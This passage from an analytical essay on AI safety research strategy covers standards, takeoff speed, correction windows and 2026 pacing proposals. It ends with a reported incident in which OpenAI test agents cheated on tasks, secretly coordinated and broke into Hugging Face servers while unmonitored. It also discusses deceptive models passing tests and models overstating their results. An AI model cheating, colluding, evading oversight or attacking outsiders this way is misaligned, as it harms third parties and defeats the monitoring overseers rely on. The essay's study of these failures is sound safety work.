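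Diversity can be expensive, however. Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid Scientist AI because it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models, and they suggest that governments fund such work. They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if models began to resist shutdown, developers could switch to an existing training method designed to prevent that.

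Developers could find out how independent their layers are by testing them together. Suppose testers launch 1,000 attacks and two layers each miss 100 of them. If the layers were independent, about ten attacks would get past both. If 60 do, the second layer is adding far less than its own score suggests, and the testers can study those 60 to learn why. The test would cover only attacks the testers thought of, and a deceptive model that recognized it could make every layer look good.

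## Do standards drive research agendas or follow them?

Each of the six programs has had trouble meeting its own standard, and they reacted in different ways:

| Program | Success standard | Central assumption | Typical product | What counts as failure | Response when the standard proved hard to meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Mathematical understanding before building | Humanity gets one critical try | Theorems about idealized agents | A design that leaves the agent a reason to do harm | Kept the standard and mostly left the research |
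| Guaranteed Safe AI | A proved bound on harm, relative to a world model | Experts can model the relevant part of the world | Proof tools and verified software | An action without a proof, or a harm missing from the model | Narrowed the scope to critical software |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | No plausible story in which the method goes badly wrong | A model may behave well in every test and still be dangerous | Counterexamples and estimators | One plausible story | Moved to probability |
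| Safety cases | A reasoned argument that catastrophe is improbable | People can split the argument into claims they can check | Structured arguments with lists of gaps | A claim without good evidence | Left gaps open and treated the full case as a goal |
| Evaluations, thresholds and control | Safeguards that match what the model can do | Tests reveal an ability before it does harm | Tests, monitors and access rules | A dangerous ability without matching safeguards | Revised the rule |
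| Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Several layers that are unlikely to fail together | The layers fail for different reasons | Classifiers, sandboxes and oversight methods | Every layer failing at once | Added layers and widened monitoring |

Failure is easier to recognize under some of these standards than others. At ARC, one good counterexample is enough to reject a method. But researchers can publish a safety case with part of the argument missing, and a company that relies on layers of safeguards can always add another layer.

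### What changed first

If standards drive research, a program should change its standard before it changes its work. Few of the changes in the table happened in that order.

MIRI kept its standard when it turned to policy in 2024, but it had changed its mind about whether the research could succeed in time. ARIA also kept its standard, proof, when it moved its money to proof tools in 2025 because AI models were improving faster than expected. A change of leadership doesn't explain that decision, since Dalrymple was still in charge. ARIA later put more emphasis on making society more resilient under a new director, Ammann, so that shift may reflect her views as well as the political changes she cited.

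The AI companies usually changed their standards in response to something other than their research agendas. Anthropic reacted to the limits of its tests and later to its competitors. OpenAI reacted to the Hugging Face break-in and early tests of Astra. Google DeepMind chose its methods partly because it thought powerful AI might arrive soon.

Google DeepMind's interpretability research changed in a similar way. Arb Research's list of the team's 2025 publications includes a report of negative results with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into simpler features. After these disappointing results, the team gave that work lower priority and later published a "pragmatic vision" for the field. It set an easier standard, under which researchers judge a tool by whether it helps with a concrete safety problem, not by whether it fully explains the network.

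ARC is the clearest exception. Counterexamples in the vault problem led ARC's researchers to study explanations and then to estimate probabilities. Those steps can be explained without a new deadline or funder. The gaps in Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch similarly became part of a research agenda.

The wiki page *Technical AI Safety Research* attributes the field's growing interest in control and evaluations to time pressure, citing MIRI's 2024 announcement. But Anthropic and OpenAI published their first threshold policies in 2023, so the announcement cannot have prompted those policies, although the same worry about time may have.

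### Looking where the light is

John Wentworth argues that alignment researchers mostly work on what is easy, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), he imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on ARC's vault problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for governance work. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. The field ends up with more people like Bob, whether or not debate was the better problem.

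Uneven attrition can change a field quickly. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year half of those on hard problems leave, along with a tenth of those on easy ones. After three years, about 13 people remain on the hard problems and 73 on the easy ones. The share of researchers working on easy problems has risen from 50 to 85 percent, although nobody has lowered their standard.

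Wentworth thinks individuals also avoid hard problems. In another of his examples, Carol realizes that a thief could tamper with any sensor she relies on. She thinks for a few seconds about how to do without reliable sensors, doesn't see where to start, and goes back to an easier version of the problem. She can then tell herself that the easier version is useful progress, or that future AI systems will solve the rest.

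He applies the same idea to companies, in a story where a company's plans determine its standard. A chief executive who wants to build advanced AI hears from two safety experts. One expert's view rules out a race to build it, while the other's could, with some effort, be read as allowing one. The executive adopts the second view as company policy.

Parts of the six programs' history fit this account. MIRI eventually did what Alice did, and even its original choice of mathematics was partly practical. Anthropic and OpenAI both added conditions about competitors to their safety policies, which made it easier for them to continue.

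However, the researchers in Wentworth's essay are invented, and he mostly takes it for granted that the field has gone wrong. He also concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones. One reviewer thought much of what he criticizes was researchers sensibly prioritizing problems they can make progress on, but agreed that AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* nearly reverses Wentworth's argument. It argues that almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often with crude tricks, and that alignment will likely work the same way, which is why it is skeptical of ARC's mathematics. If this is right, researchers who follow their results are learning what works, and a strict theoretical standard would stop them from following those results.

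### Counting the agendas

Arb Research's 2025 review labels each agenda by how hard a problem it targets, which gives a rough picture of where people work. In the average case, which its methods section calls "optimistic", a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning, and models have difficulty deceiving people on the first attempt. In the worst case, AI systems commonly seek power and deceive people. The pessimistic case lies between these two.

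The entries in the review add up as follows, with staff totals rounded to the nearest ten:

| Target case | Agendas | Estimated full-time staff | Agendas without a staff estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 25 | At least 550 | 8 |
| Pessimistic | 19 | 230 to 660 | 0 |
| Worst | 18 | 230 to 700 | 2 |
| Mixed or no label | 12 | 130 to 340 | 1 |

Staff are spread less evenly than agendas across the average, pessimistic and worst cases. The average-case total leaves out people who adjust models by training on their outputs, who the review estimates number more than 500. Including them would raise the average-case minimum to about 1,050, more than twice the combined minimum for the pessimistic and worst cases. Among the worst-case agendas, an estimated 1 to 10 people do ARC's kind of work, 5 to 50 work on control, and 10 to 100 work on Guaranteed Safe AI. More than 100 people work on testing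 models' capabilities, an average-case agenda.

This is what Wentworth's account would predict, but the labels are only the reviewers' best guesses. They spent about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the subjects. They took the categories from Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024), which warns that deciding where each field belongs is "inherently subjective".

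Ngo put mechanistic interpretability in the pessimistic category. Arb Research put its closest equivalent, the reverse engineering of neural networks, in the worst-case category, with 100 to 200 staff. Moving that entry to the pessimistic category would reduce the worst-case minimum from about 230 people to 130 and raise the pessimistic minimum to about 330.

The labels also don't record success standards. Ngo used "worst-case" for research on preventing a model's rarest and most harmful behavior, while Arb Research used it for research that would help if alignment turned out to be very hard. Arb Research's worst-case group includes tests for deception, for example, but a model that passes such a test has not met a worst-case standard.

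The totals have other problems. The same person can appear under several agendas, and the reviewers split and merged agendas as they went. A commenter from AE Studio found that three paper titles in the company's entry did not exist, although the links led to real work. The entry now has the correct titles. The review also leaves out policy work, so it misses most of what MIRI now does.

A single-year count cannot show whether the standards or the agendas came first. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an earlier survey in the series, says the active agendas had "changed completely" in five years. That much turnover gives researchers many chances to change direction, but it does not show why they did.

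### What the papers report

If researchers work to a worst-case standard, their papers should contain worst-case results. Navaie wants the field to adopt this norm and others. For any major safety claim, at least one independent team should try to break the result. Researchers should also report their failures and keep an up-to-date list of what they do not know.

To see how far current practice is from these norms, Navaie ran a pilot study of ten alignment papers: four on training with human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on mechanistic interpretability and one on robustness. Navaie coded all ten papers alone.

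| What Navaie looked for | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 of 10 | 0% to 27.8% |
| A substantial discussion of remaining risks or limitations | 9 of 10 | 59.6% to 98.2% |

The four papers with worst-case results were the three on red-teaming and safety evaluation and the one on robustness. The 40 percent figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of papers, and a sample with more papers on human feedback would probably have given a lower percentage.

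The split between subfields is more informative. Researchers who red-team models report how those models behave under attack, so their methods may determine their standard. But people who already care about the worst case may also choose to work on red-teaming, and the pilot cannot separate these explanations.

The absence of independent verification does not depend on the mix of subfields in the same way, because none of them had any. Navaie counted replications, outside audits and external red-team studies as verification. With only ten papers in the sample, the true share of independently verified papers could still be more than a quarter. Navaie calls the figures indicative and is working on a sample of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

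Navaie expects anyone who is alone in adopting strict norms to be at a disadvantage, and so treats adoption as a coordination problem, much as Anthropic did with some of its safeguards. Researchers and companies can both fall short of a standard they believe in if meeting it burdens them more than it burdens their competitors.

### Same pressure, different responses

The case that standards independently influence research agendas rests on how differently the programs responded to rapid AI progress, which affected all of them. MIRI could have moved into control or evaluations, where researchers were getting results, but neither would have given it the understanding it wanted. It chose to seek more time instead. Christiano returned to ARC even though he thought its most ambitious goals were unlikely to be achieved. Neither choice looks like an attempt to adjust a standard to fit what a group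 can already do.

ARC also allows a comparison within one organization, since *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes it as working on both mathematical theory and evaluations. The theorists wanted a method that would solve the technical problem, while the evaluations could help people gain time. ARC's views on AI timelines cannot by themselves explain why it pursued both, although the two kinds of work also require different skills.

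Ngo thinks concern about the worst case should guide the choice of research. He compares AI safety to computer security, where good engineers would in principle make every program secure as they wrote it, but in practice tend to neglect security unless it is some team's main priority. He classifies adversarial robustness, control and agent foundations as worst-case research, though they have little in common as daily work. A standard can therefore rule out many projects without determining which of the remaining ones a group will choose.

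The most likely explanation is that outside events usually start a change of agenda, while the standard limits which changes a program will accept. Six cases cannot establish this, especially since each had a recognizable standard, which is what made them easy to compare. The type of organization also matters, since MIRI could call for a halt to AI development without giving up a product and OpenAI could not.

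A standard and an agenda can also have a common cause, such as how many chances researchers expect developers to have to get alignment right. One reader of Ngo's essay distinguished "fragile" methods, which work if developers can tolerate failures and fix the system after each one, from "robust" methods, which they need if they cannot tolerate even one. A researcher who expects many chances can reasonably accept a lower standard and study today's models, but one who expects a single chance has reason to reject both. MIRI expects a single chance, while gradual progress of the kind Google DeepMind assumes would give developers several.

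## Takeoff speed and the time left to correct mistakes

MIRI's belief that humanity will get only one chance comes from an argument by its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Engineers usually learn from failures. When a bridge falls down, investigators find out why, and the next bridge is stronger. Yudkowsky thinks this stops working once an AI is capable enough to kill everyone, because if that AI is misaligned, nobody will survive to build a better one. He calls the first use of such a system the "first critical try".

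In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he thinks ordinary human science could solve every alignment problem he lists if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He compares the situation to the early history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used the sigmoid, a function that squeezes each unit's output into the range between 0 and 1. Training sends a correction signal backward through the layers, and the sigmoid cuts that signal to at most a quarter of its size at each layer. Ignoring other factors, less than a millionth of the signal is left after ten layers. The sigmoid was eventually replaced by a simpler function, the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Yudkowsky expects that alignment also has simple solutions that really work, but that developers will have to make the critical try with the equivalent of sigmoids.

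A fast takeoff strengthens this argument but isn't strictly necessary for it. Even if AI improves slowly, some system will be the first that could succeed in taking over.

### Practice before the critical try

Paul Christiano agrees with much of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks powerful AI could well disempower humanity deliberately and irreversibly, and he agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try. He disagrees that developers can learn nothing useful from earlier tries, because he thinks they can produce and study small-scale alignment failures, much as engineers in other fields do. He also expects AI systems to become more capable gradually, so earlier ones can help with safety research before later ones become too dangerous to use.

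Christiano does not assume that people will make good use of the practice. He doubts there will be a "fire alarm", an event that convinces everyone of the danger, and thinks a strong consensus may not form until AI systems already pose a meaningful risk of catastrophe each year. Even then, the world might respond badly. Unlike an unsolved problem in aerodynamics, which stops an airplane from flying, an unsolved alignment problem doesn't stop a company from building its next model.

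Progress could also be gradual for years and then jump. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that a way of generating much better training data might cause such a jump. Developers would then find it hard to stop at a system that can do research on its own but isn't yet far more capable than people. Any plan to have AI do the safety research depends on being able to stop there.

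Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives a more modest reply. He thinks humanity has a better than 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field barely grows and makes no surprising discoveries. AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align, or developers might align them with simple measures, such as training some AIs to argue that others are dangerous. He expects the takeoff to be explosive by historical standards, with perhaps only months between roughly human-level AI and far more capable AI, but he thinks a very large number of aligned AI workers could do a lot of safety work in those months.

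Karnofsky considers three objections: that AI might get far beyond its supervisors too quickly, that even human-level AI might be hard to build without dangerous goals, and that a few misaligned AIs might win even if aligned ones outnumber them. He gives each less than a 50 percent chance of being right, but the combined risk could still be high. If each had an independent 40 percent chance, the probability that at least one is right would be 78 percent.

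One of the signs Karnofsky found encouraging has since weakened. When he wrote, developers trained the most capable models mainly on text and used very little reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for deceiving its supervisors. He guessed that this would change, and it has. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well. On a scale of general capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

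### Safe and dangerous inputs

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls a situation a "safe input" if an AI in that situation could not succeed in going rogue, and a "dangerous input" if it could. Developers can test a model on safe inputs as often as they like and correct whatever goes wrong, but they cannot do this with dangerous inputs, because a failed test might itself be the catastrophe. The model's good behavior therefore has to carry over from safe inputs to dangerous ones, and nobody can safely check beforehand that it will. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes."

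Suppose the company with the invoice-paying agent starts it on an account holding $1,000 and raises the balance tenfold every time the agent does well. Even with such gradual progress, the account will eventually hold enough to ruin the company. Before that point, the agent will have handled only sums that were not worth stealing, so an agent that meant to steal would have behaved well the whole time.

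So gradual progress weakens Yudkowsky's argument without removing it. The company can learn a lot about how the agent handles money, and an honest agent with a quirk in its training will probably reveal it while the sums are small. A deceptive agent won't. Carlsmith therefore divides the problem into four steps:

1. Make sure that the AI follows instructions on safe inputs.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking this good behavior.
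3. Study how its behavior carries over from one safe situation to another, until there is good reason to expect the same on dangerous inputs.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

He considers the first three very hard and says they will take significant scientific progress, which he hopes AI labor will speed up. He does not offer the list as a solution, and it is useful here mainly because it shows when trial and error stops working. Developers can do the third step by trial and error if they have succeeded at the second, but otherwise more trials will give them more misleading evidence.

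Developers can also move the line between safe and dangerous inputs. With the bank's one-day hold, a theft that a clerk would catch cannot succeed, so the company can let the agent handle a much larger account and still learn from its mistakes. A longer correction window thus makes some dangerous inputs safe, as long as somebody notices the failure and the AI cannot prevent the repair.

### A model of repeated correction

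Some simple arithmetic shows how much correction could matter. The numbers below are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose developers build N generations of models. Each has a chance p of a serious failure, and if it fails, people have a chance c of correcting the failure before the harm becomes irreversible. A generation ends in irreversible harm only if it fails and nobody corrects it in time, which has a probability of p(1 − c). If the generations are independent, the chance of avoiding irreversible harm in all of them is

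(1 − p(1 − c))ᴺ.

With 20 generations and a 10 percent chance of failure in each, the result depends almost entirely on c:

| Share of failures corrected in time | Chance of avoiding irreversible harm |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% |

Without any correction, reaching 98 percent would require p to be 0.001. Correcting 99 percent of failures therefore has the same effect as making failures a hundred times rarer. This is the strongest argument for relying on several imperfect protections and repairing them as they fail, because developers might plausibly achieve a failure rate of one in ten.

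The chance of a timely repair depends on how long people have. Let T be the correction window and τ the average time a repair takes, counting from the first sign of trouble. If an unfinished repair is equally likely to be completed in any given week, then

c = 1 − e^(−T/τ).

With an average repair time of two months and a window of six, 5 percent of failures go uncorrected, and the chance of getting through all 20 generations is about 90 percent. If the window shrinks to three months, 22 percent go uncorrected and the chance falls to 64 percent. Only the ratio of the window T to the average repair time τ matters, so developers could offset the shorter window by repairing failures twice as fast.

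The formula also leaves out failures that stay hidden until it is too late to correct them, such as those deceptive alignment would produce. If a tenth of all failures are of this kind, c cannot exceed 90 percent, and the chance of avoiding irreversible harm cannot exceed 82 percent, however long the window is.

Yudkowsky in effect argues that c is zero for one generation. Suppose people can correct 99 percent of failures in the first 19 generations but none in the last. The overall chance of success falls from 98 to 88 percent, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the last generation. Practice on earlier generations might reduce that risk. If developers learned enough from each generation to make the next one 10 percent less likely to fail, the last would have only a 1.4 percent chance of failing, and the overall chance of success would return to 98 percent. But if the last generation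 were so different that it had a 90 percent chance of failing despite the practice, the overall chance of success would be about 10 percent.

Christiano and Yudkowsky can therefore agree on the formula and still disagree about how much evidence success with correctable systems provides about the first uncorrectable one, which is also the question in Carlsmith's third step. A slower takeoff gives developers more time to study that question but doesn't answer it.

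### How fast is AI advancing?

The time left to correct mistakes depends on how soon more capable models arrive. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic is the most detailed outside evidence on this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

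METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's overall estimate was roughly double the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how well it applies to ordinary work.

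Unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump followed by the usual pace. He also reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. If specialists were surprised by what was happening inside a company, governments and the public are unlikely to notice in time that the period for correcting mistakes is shrinking.

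METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that much of this redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

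In the model, doubling the pace would cut the window from six months to three if repairs took as long as before. But if AI also doubled the speed of repairs, the odds wouldn't change. So it would help to know how much of Anthropic's effort goes into safety. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR reached a conclusion.

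In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra works out what a doubled pace of progress implies about the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Progress comes from better software and more computing power. If each normally contributes half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double its pace. If software contributes two-thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

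Software progress in turn depends on both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labor, so AI must have made labor four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates a factor of ten, which is like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic employees informally report a factor of about twelve.

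She warns that the process could keep accelerating, since better models speed up the research that produces better models, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If, again only as an illustration, each window were half as long as the one before, starting at six months, and repairs still took two months on average, people would correct 95 percent of failures in the first generation, 78 percent in the second, 53 percent in the third and 31 percent in the fourth. Harder ideas or a shortage of computing power could slow this down, but according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year.

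At least part of the acceleration has a simpler explanation. In a recent entry on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's pace of progress on a public version of the index also roughly doubled, in 2024. That happened when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and nobody credited AI coding agents. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later. Each company sped up once, which looks more like two companies adopting the same technique at different times than like AI improving itself.

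This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers and METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It would also make compounding less likely, because a new technique can only be introduced once. METR believes AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders have no good way to decide between the two explanations.

### What the loss curve adds

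OpenAI's published data suggest an even sharper change. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on the same private sample of the company's code in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, the typical probability that models gave the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 percent a year before February 2026 and by about 17 percent a year afterward.

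The later trend rests on only a few months of data. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and solved the problem around March 2026. On this account, the company then gained the benefits of two years of ordinary research all at once, and could also use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. If so, the steep part of the curve is a one-time catch-up and will flatten. gw does not claim to know this is true, but treats it as the default explanation.

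Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows. The broader capability indexes don't show the break in trend seen in the loss curve. METR hypothesizes that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A sevenfold change in the loss curve therefore doesn't mean the correction window is a seventh as long.

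### What agents still do badly

Two studies of AI agents working alone suggest a slower takeoff. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

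These studies are compatible with METR's. METR measured how fast people and AI systems together improve a company's models, while Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested what AI can do without people. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If people still have to supply the best ideas, that limits how much the process can speed up. But one training method and two research questions are a small sample, and the models in such tests go out of date within months.

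AI might shorten the correction window faster than it speeds up repairs, though no one has measured the two speeds side by side. AI is fastest at work with a clear score, which includes much of what makes models more capable. Finding out why a model misbehaved, and whether a repair removed the cause or only hid it, is closer to the open-ended research that the agents in these studies did badly. The models in Epoch AI's study also overstated their results, which is a serious fault in an assistant that is supposed to report whether a safety problem is gone.

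### Buying time

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems improve their successors. He still opposes stopping or pausing development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

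The speed limit would be a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a government agency could extend the period. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay.

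Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these measures would do to the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The estimates in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) are medians of very wide ranges:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait after every model improvement | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
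| 14 days' wait throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimate was that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, a figure Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. By January the company will have better methods, so the postponed run will produce a better model than it would have in November.

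The delay can still serve Anthropic's stated aim, which was to have better security and alignment in place when training begins. Lifland's estimate is about when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks is a useful amount of time for the company to fix a known weakness in how it guards its model, but the delay doesn't give everyone else six more weeks to prepare.

In the illustrative model, a wait also helps more when it applies to every generation. A three-month window and two-month repairs gave a 64 percent chance of avoiding irreversible harm. Adding 14 days to every window raises that chance to 70 percent, and adding 60 or 90 days raises it to 85 or 90 percent. Adding six weeks to a single window raises it by less than one percentage point. These figures overstate the benefit of waiting periods, because Amodei's rule would restrict only the use of a model to improve later ones. It would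 give people more time to discover that a model had sabotaged its successor's training, but no more time to stop a model that was already attacking a power grid.

A limit on progress also needs a way to measure progress. The shared limits that OpenAI proposed in November would depend partly on perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. To encourage this, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own figures, although he said they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing its loss curve too, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. A company that had reached the limit could keep making its model more capable through reinforcement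 learning, which has alignment problems of its own. It could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

Developers can improve their odds without slowing down if they make repairs faster. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. In the model, cutting the average repair from two months to one improves the odds as much as doubling every window, and the company gives up less of its lead over competitors.

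A company's lead over its rivals limits how long it can wait. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months. If a company with a six-month lead waited 90 days for each generation and its rivals didn't wait at all, it could lose the lead after two generations. A law could impose the same wait on all American companies, but not on Chinese ones.

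Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations. He would resume it only if the negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but he believes that companies can build AI safely without a pause. They disagree largely about how long the remaining alignment problems will take to solve. Waiting periods of 60 to 90 days could help substantially if the problems take months, but if they take years, people would still be working on the first serious failure when the next several generations of AI arrived.

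## Error correction in the incidents of 2026

Nobody has measured how often AI developers catch a failure in time, so the previous section used invented correction rates. Several incidents in 2026 provide real dates. In each, AI agents did something to outsiders that nobody had asked for, and the organization running them later published an account of it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests on isolated machines, but turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.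 Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Most agents had already obtained the answer by cheating, but they believed OpenAI would also check how they got it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

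Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that there had been signs of trouble for weeks:

| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders responsible for handling incidents remained unaware of the message board |
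| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | Staff traced it to a test, and the people on call advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken over a shared software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the known weakness and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
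| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to the break-in on July 20 |

The June alert came two weeks before the attack, and people saw it but misjudged it. In early July they repaired one weakness without recognizing that the agents were working together. The agents were back on the internet a day after testing resumed.

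Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its role nine days after the attack began, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI then moved quickly, telling the public on July 21 and stopping all training and use of the main model by July 25. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

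The attack was over before OpenAI understood what had happened. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the investigators thought OpenAI had probably shut down the tests without realizing what the agents were doing. If so, the attack ended largely by accident, and the limited damage is little evidence of how well OpenAI could have stopped it on purpose.

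### Why nobody was watching

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on these tests. The company had concentrated them on models its employees were using and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. According to Constantin, Pachocki's explanation was that the company had underestimated the model.

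OpenAI also looked for causes in the model's training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that elaborate forms of cheating became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model, and that training then reinforced them. The agents also rarely gave up on a task and were too ready to adopt one another's goals. One agent hesitated because it thought the attack was unauthorized, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

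The main repair was to extend the monitoring, which adds about 20 percent to the computation for the models it covers. Under the system OpenAI announced in August, activation probes, the first monitoring layer described earlier, run at every token a model produces. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

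OpenAI says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test, because while investigating the attack, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognize the kinds of behavior involved. The system may still miss a new attack.

The rule about pausing may matter more than the detectors. In June, staff had an alert but let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have required them to have a reason for continuing.

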